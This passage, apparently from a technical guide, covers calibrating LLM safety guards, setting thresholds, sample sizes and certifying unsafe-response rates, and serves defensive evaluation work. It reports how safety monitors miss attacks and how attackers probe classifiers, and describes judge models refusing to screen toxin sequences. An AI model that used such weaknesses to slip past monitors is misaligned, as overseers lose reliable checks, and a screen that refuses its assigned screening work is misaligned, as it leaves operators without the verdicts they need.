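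**Contextual calibration** starts by giving the guard an input with no content, such as a space or "N/A". If the guard assigns "unsafe" a probability of 0.70 on that input, some of that is presumably a bias towards the word itself. To correct for this, the method divides each label's probability on a real input by its probability on the content-free input, then rescales the results to add up to 1. This can also offset a bias towards the first or last option, like the one Hu found by swapping labels, as long as the bias is about the same with and without content.

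**Batch calibration** works the same way, but uses the guard's average probabilities over a batch of real messages in place of the blank input.

| Original score | Temperature (T = 2.68) | Platt (a = 0.5, b = −0.37) | Contextual (blank input at 0.70) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.30 |
| 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.98 |

The two methods that don't use labels make assumptions that are doubtful for a security screen. A blank message is harmless, so a guard that confidently labels it "safe" may be correct, but contextual calibration treats that confidence as bias. WildGuard gave a blank prompt a 99.5% chance of being safe, so the method multiplies the odds of "unsafe" by 199, which raises an "unsafe" score of 2% to 80%.

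Batch calibration has a similar problem when attacks are rare, because it also treats an uneven average as a bias. If a screen's scores average 1% because few messages are dangerous, the method multiplies each score's odds by 99, so a score of 2% becomes 67%.

### What the corrections achieved

Liu and colleagues tested temperature scaling, contextual calibration and batch calibration, but not Platt scaling or isotonic regression. The figures below are percentage-point changes in each guard's average ECE, so negative numbers are improvements.

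| Correction | Prompts: guards improved | Prompts: range of changes | Responses: guards improved | Responses: range of changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 4 of 6 | −2.2 to +0.1 | 8 of 9 | −3.3 to +3.1 |
| Contextual | 5 of 6 | −2.9 to +9.7 | 2 of 9 | −7.1 to +21.9 |
| Batch | 0 of 6 | +0.6 to +6.9 | 5 of 9 | −2.8 to +3.2 |

They conclude that contextual calibration works best for prompts and temperature scaling for responses. That is a fair reading of the averages, but the gains are small compared with errors of 14% to 29%, and I'd be especially wary of the result for prompts.

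Two of the seven prompt datasets contain only harmful requests, so any shift towards "unsafe" lowers the error on them. Contextual calibration cut WildGuard's expected calibration error (ECE) on HarmBench's plain requests from 6.3% to 0.1%, but raised it from 33.8% to 58.7% on OpenAI's moderation dataset, where most prompts are safe.

The jailbreak results follow the same pattern. Contextual calibration lowered the error of all five guards that had scored a blank prompt as probably safe. It raised the error from 40.4% to 54.5% for Aegis Defensive, which had scored the blank prompt as probably unsafe.

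Temperature scaling did better when the labels came from the right kind of text. Liu and colleagues had fitted each temperature on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts, and applied it everywhere else. In a further test, they fitted it on 100 examples from WildGuardMix's own training data:

| ECE on WildGuardMix prompts | Uncorrected | T from XSTest | T from 100 WildGuardMix examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 28.6% | 26.0% | 19.9% |
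| Llama Guard 2 | 26.8% | 26.0% | 19.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 20.5% | 20.4% | 16.4% |

A team with time to label 100 of its own messages would probably gain more from them than from a larger public dataset.

### Why a poor judge stays poor

Temperature scaling never changes which of two messages has the higher score. Neither does Platt scaling with a positive a, and with two labels the contextual and batch methods don't either, since they multiply all the odds by the same number. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it stays exactly the same. The ten invented messages with an AUROC of 0.83 would still have an AUROC of 0.83 after any of these corrections. (Isotonic regression can change it slightly, because merging groups creates ties.)

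Hu's tests of six general-purpose models show that temperature scaling can improve a judge's calibration without reducing its false positives. All six models were overconfident, with best-fitting temperatures from 2.7 to 9.0. Scaling cut their ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0, much more than Liu and colleagues found, probably because Hu fitted each temperature on half of the pooled test items and measured the result on the other half. Llama 3.1 8B's ECE fell from 37% to 12%, but the model flagged 85% of the harmless items both before and after scaling.

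OLMo 2 7B had the lowest expected calibration error (ECE) of the five models in Hu's main ranking, yet it missed 54% of the harmful items. Its confidence also predicted its mistakes poorly. When Hu set aside the half of the items each model was least confident about, as if for human review, Gemma 2 9B's error rate fell from 17% on all items to 8% on the rest, while OLMo's fell only from 32% to 25%.

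Rescaling can still change a screen's verdicts if nobody adjusts the threshold. With T = 2.68, a score of 0.90 becomes 0.69. A team that keeps its threshold at 0.90 after the correction will block only messages that originally scored above 0.997. Choosing the threshold on labelled data after any correction avoids this problem.

Calibration also depends on the base rate. About half of Hu's items were harmful. Suppose a team takes a guard that is perfectly calibrated on such a set and uses it on traffic where 0.1% of messages are harmful. Even if the harmful and harmless messages look just like those in the labelled set, the odds for every score fall by a factor of 999. A score of 0.95 then means a 1.9% chance that the message is harmful. The team can correct for this by dividing the odds by 999, but only if it knows the base rate.

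### Newer guards

*Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve released guards and the paper's own LLaDA-Guard on seven datasets that LLaDA-Guard was not trained on. The table shows seven of these thirteen guards. Log loss is the average of −ln(q), where q is the probability the guard gave to the correct label, so confident mistakes raise it sharply. The ranking score is the area under the precision-recall curve, where 100 is perfect.

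| Guard | ECE | Log loss | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 8.8% | 0.33 | 92.7 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 9.5% | 0.47 | 87.3 |
| WildGuard 7B | 10.9% | 0.48 | 92.7 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 11.9% | 0.40 | 87.7 |
| NemoGuard 8B | 12.6% | 0.50 | 90.6 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 12.7% | 1.69 | 84.1 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 13.8% | 0.48 | 94.1 |

Qwen3Guard 8B, a 2025 model, ranked items best but had a higher ECE than Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, both from 2024. Llama Guard 4 also had a higher ECE than Llama Guard 3. Its log loss was well above 0.69, which is what a guard would get by scoring every item at 0.5, so it must have been extremely confident in some of its wrong answers.

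These errors are lower than the ones Liu and colleagues reported, but that isn't evidence that guard models have become better calibrated. Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard appear in both studies, and their ECE is lower in the newer one on all five datasets that the studies share. For example, WildGuard's ECE on OpenAI's moderation dataset is 33.8% in Liu and colleagues' study and 20.6% in the newer one. Both studies tested the same released models, so the difference presumably comes from how each group ran them or calculated the error.

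LLaDA-Guard scores a message by hiding some of its words and measuring how well it can fill them in when told that the message is safe and when told that it is unsafe. The score depends on which label makes the actual words more likely. Lek and colleagues argue that this makes the guard less likely to base its score on one alarming phrase. LLaDA-Guard had the best ECE and log loss of the thirteen, but its developers ran the comparison, and its lead over Llama Guard 3 on ECE is under one point.

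Rescaling cannot always correct the confidence scores of guards that reason before answering. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) found that rescaling with a single temperature cut the expected calibration error (ECE) from 4.3% to 1.5% for a guard that returns only a label. In the same study, 99.8% of the reasoning guard's scores were 0 or 1, and rescaling cannot separate messages that have the same score.

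Unfamiliar formats can also produce large errors. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *UniGuard*, tested six open guards on records of AI agents' actions and on two datasets where the prompt supplies its own safety policy. Every guard had an ECE above 30% on at least one of the three. Qwen3Guard 0.6B had an ECE of 49% on the agent records, but only 4.5% on OpenAI's moderation prompts. (Lek and colleagues give 28.8% for the same guard on the same prompts. They ran it in its strict mode, which may explain part of the difference.)

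Pham and colleagues then retrained Qwen3Guard 0.6B on 1,000 safety cases, each rewritten as a prompt, a response, a conversation and a record of agents at work. Without correction, the retrained guard's expected calibration error averaged 30% over the three datasets. Temperature scaling reduced it to 18%, contextual calibration to 15%, and a penalty for overconfidence, applied during training, to 8%. The penalty hardly changed the guard's F1 scores. On the agent records, F1 was 66% with or without the penalty.

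## Choosing a threshold that keeps errors under a stated limit

A team can set a workable threshold on badly calibrated scores if it has labelled examples on which to count the errors. It still has to decide which errors to limit.

A team can set a limit on false positives. If reviewers can handle 100 false alarms in every 100,000 items, the team picks the lowest threshold at which the screen blocks no more than 0.1% of harmless items, and accepts the remaining misses. It can instead limit the miss rate by picking the highest threshold that still catches, say, 95% of the dangerous examples, and accept the false alarms. A third option is to weight each kind of error by the harm it causes and look for the threshold with the lowest expected harm.

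### Pricing the errors

Let p be the probability that an item is dangerous, C_FP the cost of a false alarm and C_FN the cost of a miss. Blocking does harm only if the item is harmless, so it costs (1 − p)·C_FP on average. Allowing costs p·C_FN. Blocking is cheaper when

(1 − p)·C_FP < p·C_FN

which rearranges to

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a false alarm carries a loss of 5 and a missed threat a loss of 5,000, the screen should block any item whose probability of being a threat is above 5 / 5,005, or about 0.1%. If 0.1% of all items are threats, the screen would block every item that looks even slightly more suspicious than average.

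The rule works here only if the probabilities are accurate near 0.1%. Suppose a guard gives each message in a group a score of 0.01%, but 1% of them are dangerous. The rule would allow them, with an expected loss of 50 per message, compared with about 5 for blocking them. The mistake would hardly affect the result of the usual calibration test, because the test puts all such messages in one bin of very confident "safe" verdicts.

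Counting errors on labelled examples avoids the problem. If m(t) is the miss rate at threshold t, f(t) the false positive rate and b the base rate, the expected cost per item is

cost(t) = b·m(t)·C_FN + (1 − b)·f(t)·C_FP

The team does need an estimate of b from live traffic.

Suppose a team has labelled 400 dangerous and 2,000 harmless messages and split them at random, half for choosing the threshold and half for testing it. The table gives invented results for the first half and the consequences for 100,000 live items, of which 0.1% are dangerous.

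| Threshold | Missed (of 200) | Harmless blocked (of 1,000) | Miss rate | False positive rate | Cost per 100,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2 | 240 | 1% | 24% | 125,000 |
| 0.30 | 8 | 90 | 4% | 9% | 65,000 |
| 0.50 | 14 | 40 | 7% | 4% | 55,000 |
| 0.70 | 30 | 10 | 15% | 1% | 80,000 |
| 0.90 | 70 | 1 | 35% | 0.1% | 175,000 |

A false positive budget of 1% selects 0.70, a maximum miss rate of 5% selects 0.30, and the lowest cost is at 0.50.

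The cost column depends on reweighting the labelled data to the real base rate. One in six labelled messages is dangerous, compared with one in a thousand live ones. Without reweighting, a team that chose the threshold with the lowest error cost on the choosing half would pick 0.10, because misses would make up most of the cost. On live traffic, that threshold would block about 24,000 harmless items in every 100,000 and cost more than twice as much as a threshold of 0.50.

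### Why the best result is too good

The team then runs its chosen threshold on the testing half. Invented results for all three candidates might look like this:

| Threshold | Reason for choosing it | Choosing half | Testing half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | misses at most 5% | 4.0% | 5.5% |
| 0.50 | lowest cost | 55,000 | 69,000 |
| 0.70 | false positives at most 1% | 1.0% | 1.3% |

Some thresholds look better than they are because of which messages happened to land in the half of the data used to choose them, and a team that picks the best result will tend to choose one of those thresholds. The effect grows with the number of options the team tries. If twenty prompts each truly miss 10% of attacks, and the team tests them all on 100 attacks, the best of the twenty will appear to miss about 5% (assuming independent errors). The effect is smaller when the team chooses only a threshold for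 a single judge, because neighbouring thresholds share most of their errors, but teams usually try several prompts and models as well.

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) built detectors for requests that ask Google's Gemini model for help with cyberattacks. Most of the detectors were probes, small classifiers that read the internal activity of the model answering the user and so need very little extra compute. They trained each design from 100 random starting points, picked the version with the lowest error on a validation set, and measured it on separate test sets. Another of the 100 versions often did much better on the test sets than the one picked. Reporting that version's result would have overstated the design's performance, because nobody could have known to pick it without seeing the test results.

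The testing half gives an unbiased estimate only once. If the team dislikes the result and picks another threshold, it has used the testing half for choosing and needs newly labelled examples to test the new threshold.

### Operating points at Google and Anthropic

Kramár and colleagues, whose findings Google DeepMind used in deploying probes for Gemini, set thresholds by weighted error. They gave a weight of 50 to the false positive rate on ordinary traffic and 5 to the miss rate. Because the weights apply to rates, they have to account for how rare attacks are, so false positives can get the larger weight even when a miss is much worse. In the cost formula, the ratio of the two weights is (1 − b)·C_FP / (b·C_FN). A ratio of ten to one would suit a screen where a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm and about one request in 10,000 is an attack.

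Anthropic limits false positives in the classifiers that stop its Claude models from helping with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes several versions set to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot use. In one version, a small classifier checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a larger classifier, so a false alarm from the small classifier only adds some computation. Cunningham and colleagues therefore set the small classifier's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks from their internal test sets, and applied the 0.1% limit to the larger classifier.

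The published operating point for the latest version comes from Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic between 1 December 2025 and 1 January 2026, when the system ran without acting on its verdicts. A probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges to a second classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% of all exchanges. If nearly all the traffic was harmless, the false positive rate can't have been much above 0.05%, even if every flag was wrong. Calculating precision or the miss rate would require labels.

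To find misses, Cunningham and colleagues rely on paid attackers, who found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts, compared with five in 569,000 attempts on the earlier two-stage version. The difference between the published rates, 0.005 per thousand for the newer version and 0.009 for the older, is well within chance. At the older rate, one would expect only 1.7 weaknesses in 198,000 attempts.

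A threshold set to meet a limit on one collection of text also doesn't produce exactly the same refusal rate on another. Two earlier systems, both held to the 0.1% limit on WildChat, refused 0.073% and 0.038% of production traffic.

### How many examples a claim needs

If a screen's true miss rate is m, the chance that it catches all of n independent dangerous examples is (1 − m)ⁿ. A miss rate high enough to make that chance less than 5% is hard to believe after a perfect result. Setting (1 − m)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

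n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − m) ≈ 3 / m

If a judge misses none of n dangerous examples, its miss rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is under 1% therefore takes about 300 dangerous examples without a miss, and showing that it is under 0.1% takes about 3,000. One miss in 300 raises the bound to 1.6%, and showing a rate under 1% with one miss takes about 475 examples.

A set of 300 examples is a minimum, because a good screen can easily fail the test at that size. A screen with a true miss rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of catching all 300. With 2,000 examples, the bound stays below 1% for up to 12 misses, and the same screen would pass about four times in five.

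The same formula applies to harmless examples and false alarms. It also assumes that the examples are independent, and near copies can make a set look much larger than it is. *BioFirewall* (Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson, 2026) presents a rule-based program that checks plans for editing genomes before anyone carries them out. The program refused none of 288 legitimate plans, which gives an upper bound of 1.03% on its rate of wrongful refusals. But 280 of the plans differed only in the gene name, and all 288 came from three templates. Counting the templates as three independent examples gives a bound of 63.2%. Ali and colleagues report both figures.

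### What belongs in the labelled set

Labelling errors limit how low a miss rate a test can show. If 2% of the examples labelled "dangerous" are actually harmless, a perfect screen will appear to miss 2%, and adding more examples won't support a claim that it misses under 1%. Kramár and colleagues had security experts write and label their short attacks. For one test set they asked a model to disguise those attacks as stories, which could have made some of them harmless, so they had another judge check that the answers were harmful. They still suspect that labelling errors explain some of the poor results.

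The harmless half needs difficult examples too. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the first paper on Anthropic's system, reports a false positive rate of 1.5% on chemistry questions from MMLU, a general exam benchmark, and 26% on those from GPQA, a much harder graduate-level set. Anthropic would have learned very little from the easier questions alone about how often its classifiers would wrongly flag working chemists' questions. In the Gemini study, a Gemini 2.5 Flash judge blocked 0.3% of ordinary coding prompts, 14% of harmless questions about security and 20% of harmless security conversations with several turns.

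Difficult harmless examples, such as security questions, should be weighted by their share of traffic when calculating the overall false positive rate. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected blocked 0.7% of ordinary prompts and 6.7% of harmless security questions. If security questions make up 1% of harmless traffic, the overall rate is 0.99 × 0.7% + 0.01 × 6.7%, or about 0.8%. Averaging the two rates equally would give 3.7%. The 6.7% is still worth reporting separately because it is the rate security staff would experience.

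A team needs to count misses on rare attacks separately. If 297 of 300 dangerous examples are phishing emails and three are poisoned software updates, catching all 300 shows only that the miss rate on poisoned updates is below 63%. The selected probe missed 9% of short attacks, 26% of those spread over several turns and 42% of those disguised as stories. A combined miss rate would depend mostly on how many attacks of each kind the team had collected.

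A threshold can also perform worse if the difficult examples appear only in the test set. Kramár and colleagues chose their thresholds on a validation set that contained ordinary prompts and short attacks, but no harmless security questions or longer conversations, partly to see how the thresholds would perform on different data. A team that cares about a particular group of users would want that group in the data used to choose the threshold.

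### Letting the judge pass on a case

A screen can pass uncertain items to another model. Kramár and colleagues also tried setting two thresholds on the probe's score. They allowed everything below the lower threshold, blocked everything above the upper one and sent the rest to Gemini. Sending 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than using either the probe or Gemini alone. But the error bars are wide, and the published curve comes from trying thresholds on the test data.

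*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) describes a way to limit errors among the verdicts a judge gives when it doesn't abstain. Each judge is given a question and a chatbot's answer, and labels the answer "True" or "False". The questions were factual and not about security, but the same mathematics applies.

If p is the probability that the judge gives to "True", its uncertainty is

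U = −p·ln p − (1 − p)·ln(1 − p)

This is 0.69 when p is 50%, 0.20 when p is 95% or 5%, and 0 when the judge is certain. The judge keeps its verdict if U is no higher than a threshold t. The user picks α, the highest acceptable error rate among kept verdicts, and δ, the acceptable chance that the method fails to deliver it. With R(t) as the true error rate among kept verdicts, the aim is

Pr(R(t) ≤ α) ≥ 1 − δ

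To find t, Badshah and colleagues:

1. run the judge on labelled examples, recording U and whether each verdict was right;
2. count, for each candidate t, the m verdicts it would keep and the w wrong ones among them;
3. calculate an upper bound on R(t), the error rate at which w or fewer mistakes would turn up with probability δ;
4. pick the candidate that keeps the most verdicts while its bound stays at or below α.

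Suppose the error limit α is 5% and δ is 5%, so the upper bound on the error rate has 95% confidence. If a threshold keeps 400 verdicts and 12 are wrong, the observed error rate is 3% and the bound is 4.8%, so the threshold qualifies. A looser threshold that keeps 500 verdicts with 20 wrong fails because its bound is 5.8%, even though its observed rate of 4% is under the limit. When none of the m verdicts kept are wrong, the bound is about 3/m.

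The guarantee holds if the labelled examples and the live items are drawn independently from the same distribution. For a fixed threshold, whether the judge keeps a verdict depends only on the item, so the kept examples are a fair sample of the live items whose verdicts it will keep. Each kept verdict has the same chance, R(t), of being wrong, so counting mistakes among them is like counting heads from a biased coin. The true error rate exceeds the bound only if the examples contain unusually few mistakes, and the bound is set so that this happens with probability at most δ.

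However, Badshah and colleagues try many thresholds on the same labels and keep the best, which weakens the guarantee because the proof covers a threshold fixed in advance. They acknowledge this and test a correction that divides δ by the number of combinations tried. At α = 20%, the correction cut the share of items judged from 82% to 5% on one set of questions and from 74% to 30% on another. They regard it as far too strict, because neighbouring thresholds keep nearly the same verdicts, and use uncorrected thresholds for their main results. It would be simpler to split the labels again, choose the threshold on one part and calculate the bound once on the other, which needs no correction.

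When the judge is too uncertain, the system runs a web search, adds the top three results to a new prompt and asks again, with a second threshold for the new verdict. If the judge is still too uncertain, the system abstains and marks the item for a person. (No people actually reviewed anything in the study.)

Badshah and colleagues tested four judges with 4 to 14 billion parameters on four sets of 2,000 questions, splitting each set at random 100 times. The average error among kept verdicts stayed at or below α in all 32 combinations of judge, question set and answering model. Those averages don't show how often the error in a single split exceeded α, which is the frequency δ is meant to limit.

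The search results matter less than the paper suggests. These are the shares of items on which Qwen3-8B kept its verdict at α = 20%:

| Method | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| One pass, no search | 59% | 5% |
| Judge checks its own verdict | 60% | 7% |
| Second prompt with no search results in it | 83% | 57% |
| Second prompt with search results | 100% | 74% |

Badshah and colleagues write that the methods without search reached at most 7% on HotpotQA, but their table shows 57% for the second prompt with the search results left blank. Most of the gain on those questions seems to come from the change of prompt.

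At an error limit of α = 5%, no judge kept more than 21% of its verdicts on any question set, and most kept almost none. A better uncertainty score can raise that share substantially. When Badshah and colleagues trained an add-on to predict the judge's mistakes, Qwen3-8B went from keeping no verdicts to 71% on one question set at the same limit. A poor score doesn't break the guarantee, but it leaves nearly every item for people to review. Even a screen that keeps 74% of its verdicts leaves 26,000 of every 100,000 items for review.

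A security team would also need to change what α measures, because it counts false alarms and misses together. When attacks are rare, a judge that confidently allows everything would meet a 1% limit while missing every attack. The team would instead need to apply the bound only to dangerous examples, counting an error whenever the screen allows a dangerous example without review.

Changing the judge or the task requires new labelled examples. Badshah and colleagues repeated their web searches three months later on two question sets, and many of the pages returned were different, but the average error stayed under the limit. Attackers are harder to handle than changing search results because they adjust their messages to whatever gets through, and the bound does not cover attacks unlike those in the labelled set.

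### Comparing screens at the same false positive rate

One screen can have higher recall than another just because it blocks more. To compare them fairly, a team sets both to the same false positive rate and then compares their recall. A judge that returns only a label has a fixed false positive rate, so the team has to adjust the other screen's threshold to match it.

Ali and colleagues did this with judges that read protein sequences and decided whether they were hazardous. They compared the judges with a small classifier trained on protein data, using a test set of 100 safe stand-ins for toxins and 100 harmless proteins. With at most one false alarm, the classifier caught 63% of the stand-ins. Under the same limit, Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3-next-80B and Claude Sonnet 5 each caught between 1% and 5%, and Claude Opus 4.8 caught 38%. DeepSeek-v4-flash caught 78% with 12 false alarms, while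 the classifier caught all 100 when allowed 12.

In that table, the classifier's rates cover all 200 proteins, while each judge's rates cover only the proteins it gave a verdict on. Claude Opus 4.8 judged only 29 of the 100 toxins, so its 38% is 11 toxins. DeepSeek-v4-flash's 12 false alarms give a false positive rate of 18% over the 66 or so harmless proteins it judged, but 12% over all 100 harmless proteins.

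The comparison also calls for caution because Ali and colleagues are proposing BioFirewall as an alternative to language-model judges, and the classifier's success is part of their argument. The released program uses a simpler classifier than the one they tested. The tested classifier had also been trained for this task, whereas the judges had only a prompt, and Ali and colleagues adjusted its threshold on the same proteins they used for the comparison. The 95% interval around the classifier's 63% runs from 45% to 98%. Even allowing for all this, a judge that caught one toxin in a hundred did badly, but a poor result on raw protein sequences is weak evidence of how the same judge would handle emails.

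### When the judge refuses to answer

Many of the missing verdicts were refusals. Ali and colleagues examined refusals in a larger test with 482 toxins and 362 harmless proteins. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered every time and allowed all the toxins. Claude Opus 4.8 declined to judge 76% of the toxins and 7% of the harmless proteins, and Claude Sonnet 5 declined 83% and 38%. The results for Opus and Sonnet depend almost entirely on how refusals are counted. The middle row was calculated from the published counts.

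| A refusal counts as | Opus 4.8 recall | Opus 4.8 false positive rate | Sonnet 5 recall | Sonnet 5 false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing (left out) | 28% | 1.5% | 2% | 0% |
| "allow" | 7% | 1.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| "block" | 83% | 8% | 83% | 38% |

Leaving refusals out of the error rates is unrealistic because a working screen has to handle them somehow. Counting them as "allow" lets attackers pass the screen by provoking a refusal. Counting them as "block" makes recall look respectable, but Ali and colleagues point out that in those cases the judge has reacted to something that tends to accompany danger, without screening the protein itself. Their classifier caught 99% of the toxins at a false positive rate of 8%.

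A refusal, like any unreadable answer, therefore needs a fallback rule, which the team should write down before the test. Sending refusals to a person works only if they are rare. If Claude Opus 4.8 declined live items at the same rates and 0.1% of all live items were dangerous, reviewers would receive about 6,700 of every 100,000 items, nearly all of them harmless.

The program also has to recognize a refusal. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026), a study of how to measure bias in language models, used a filter that looked for phrases typical of refusals. In one set of responses, the filter flagged 67, and a manual check found that 63 were real refusals. The other four were proper answers with a matching phrase in the middle. All 63 refusals came from one model, Llama 3.1, so a rule about refusals that hardly matters with one judge can become important when the model changes.

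A provider's usage filter sometimes blocks a request before the judge can refuse it. This happened with the requests to Claude Opus in an earlier run of the protein test, and anyone who sends dangerous material to a commercial model for screening can expect the same.

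## Testing a safety claim when most labels come from the judge

Suppose a company wants to claim that fewer than 2% of its chatbot's responses are unsafe. Reviewers have labelled 1,000 responses, and a judge has labelled 10,000 more and flagged 3% of them. The claim concerns an average, so the judge doesn't have to be right about every response. But the company can't compare the 3% directly with its 2% limit, because some of the flagged responses are harmless and the judge has missed some unsafe ones.

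### Correcting the flagged share

Let p be the true share of unsafe responses and q the share that the judge flags. The judge flags unsafe responses at its true positive rate, TPR (another name for recall), and safe ones at its false positive rate, FPR. Together they make up the flagged share:

q = p·TPR + (1 − p)·FPR

Solving for p gives

p = (q − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which epidemiologists have used since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applied it to language-model judges. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) instead multiplies the flagged share by the judge's precision, which removes false alarms but doesn't add missed cases.

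With a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 2%, a flagged share of 3% corresponds to a true rate of 1.1%. Out of 100,000 responses, about 1,136 would be unsafe, and the judge would flag 1,023 of them along with 1,977 safe ones. Two thirds of the flags would be false alarms, so the estimated true rate depends heavily on how many false alarms the company subtracts. The table keeps the TPR at 90% and changes only the FPR.

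| False positive rate | True rate if the judge flags 3% | True rate if the judge flags 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.2% | 55.1% |
| 2% | 1.1% | 54.5% |
| 3% | 0% | 54.0% |
| 4% | −1.2% | 53.5% |

An error of one percentage point in the FPR can double the estimate or reduce it to zero when danger is rare, but hardly matters when danger is common. Such an error moves the estimate by (1 − p) / (TPR − FPR) points, while a one-point error in the TPR moves it by only p / (TPR − FPR). At a true rate p of 1.1%, an error in the FPR therefore moves the estimate about 90 times as far as an equal error in the TPR. If the judge's TPR were 80% instead of 90%, the estimate would rise only from 1.1% to 1.3%.

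Some safety judges have false positive rates far above 2%. The judges behind the *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), which measures how chatbots respond to jailbreaks, missed 16.4% of hazardous responses and flagged 37.9% of safe ones. At these rates, they would flag 37.9% of responses from a chatbot that was never unsafe and 38.4% from one that was unsafe 1% of the time. The benchmark's documentation warns against reading its unsafe-response rates as precise estimates.

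The −1.2% in the table is impossible. *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies* (Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos, 2020) points out that the estimator often gives negative rates, and that it treats the test's error rates as known although they are estimates. A negative result usually means that the FPR used is too high for these items or that the sample is small. If the TPR and FPR are equal, the formula divides by zero. As *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* explains, such a test is as likely to flag a healthy person as a sick one, so its results carry no information about how common the disease is.

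*Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that monitored AI agents handling transactions and found only about a fifth of the known kinds of defect. The judge flagged nothing in one set of conversations, and the paper concludes that zero flags put no limit on the true defect rate unless people label some of the data. If the judge were known to catch 20% of the defects in that set, zero flags in 1,000 conversations would put the true rate below about 1.5%. But it might have missed every defect in the set, and only human labels could rule that out.

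### Building the uncertainty into the test

*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) turns the correction into a hypothesis test. The test starts by assuming that the unsafe rate is at or above the limit α. The company may certify the chatbot (claim a rate below α) only if the judge flags so few responses that this assumption becomes hard to believe. The test is designed so that a chatbot over the limit has at most a 5% chance of being certified.

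1. People label a small random sample. The judge labels it too, which gives estimates of its TPR and FPR.
2. The company calculates the share that the judge would flag if the chatbot were exactly at the limit: α′ = FPR + (TPR − FPR)·α.
3. It subtracts a safety margin to get a cut-off: c = α′ − 1.645·√(A + B + C).
4. The judge labels the large set, and the company certifies the chatbot if the flagged share is below c.

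The margin covers three sources of chance error:

A = α′(1 − α′) / n

B = α²·TPR(1 − TPR) / n₁

C = (1 − α)²·FPR(1 − FPR) / n₀

Here n is the size of the large set, and n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of unsafe and safe responses in the human-labelled sample. Having the judge label more responses reduces A but not B or C, which shrink only when people label more responses.

Suppose the reviewers found 11 unsafe responses among their 1,000, and the judge flagged 10 of the 11 and 20 of the 989 safe ones. At a limit of 2%, α′ is 3.8%. The company could then test its claim in three ways:

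| Test | Observed share | Cut-off | Certify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge labels, error rates treated as exact | 3.0% flagged | 3.49% | yes |
| Judge labels, with the full margin | 3.0% flagged | 2.96% | no |
| The 1,000 human labels alone | 1.1% unsafe | 1.27% | yes |

About three quarters of the variance in the full margin comes from C, the uncertainty in the false positive rate. If the judge labelled a million responses instead of 10,000, the cut-off would rise only to 3.02%.

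In the last row, the 1,000 human labels support the claim by themselves, and passing the results through the judge weakens the evidence, so using the judge doesn't reduce the labelling needed.

The 5% limit on false certifications may also be exceeded when the labelled samples are small. Feng and colleagues claim "finite-sample" control in their abstract, but their theorem allows an extra error that fades only as the labelled samples grow. They acknowledge that their approximations may be poor when failures are rare or the labelled set is tiny, and suggest exact binomial bounds as a future improvement. A related problem is that B and C are both zero if the judge makes no mistakes on the labelled sample. In one of their worked cases, the judge was right about all 25 labelled tweets, so the calculation treated it as perfect. But only 22 of those tweets were in the group used to measure false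 positives, so the true FPR could have been as high as 13%.

### Three datasets and one false certificate

Feng and colleagues tested the method on simulated data and three public datasets, drawing new samples 1,000 times in each setting. On two of the datasets, Jigsaw (online comments) and Hate Speech Offensive (tweets), they tested a slightly different claim from the company's. A small language model first classified each text as toxic or hateful, and the judge then checked its answer. The certified rate is therefore the classifier's overall error rate, which can be low even if the classifier misses many of the toxic texts, when such texts are rare.

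Only the SafeRLHF dataset tests the share of unsafe responses. It contains human safety labels for responses from Alpaca 7B, an early open-weight chatbot. Four open-weight judges labelled the same responses.

False certifications stayed at about the intended 5% on all three datasets. With a good judge, the method certified acceptable models much more often than a test on the small human-labelled set alone, but it could do worse with a poor judge. Most of the rates involved were far higher than a security team would accept. The main simulation used a limit of 25%, and one of the tweet classifiers was wrong 41% of the time, so these experiments are weak evidence about a limit of 0.1%.

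That tweet classifier also shows how a small labelled sample can produce a false certificate. Its error rate was above the 30% limit, so it should have failed. In one sample of 25 tweets, the judge flagged all eight of the classifier's mistakes but also nine of its 17 correct answers, an apparent FPR of 53%. (The FPR was between 0% and 16% in the three other samples that Feng and colleagues print.) The 53% estimate raised α′ to 67%. The judge flagged only 45% of the large set, so the classifier passed. An FPR estimate that is too high makes a model look safer than it is, because the company treats real failures as false alarms. The plain correction would have given an error rate of about −17%, which is impossible and should have stopped anyone from issuing the certificate.

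### When judge labels are worth having

For large samples, Feng and colleagues derive a condition for the judge-assisted test to certify acceptable models more often than human labels alone:

(TPR − FPR)² > [α²·TPR(1 − TPR) / p + (1 − α)²·FPR(1 − FPR) / (1 − p)] / [p(1 − p)]

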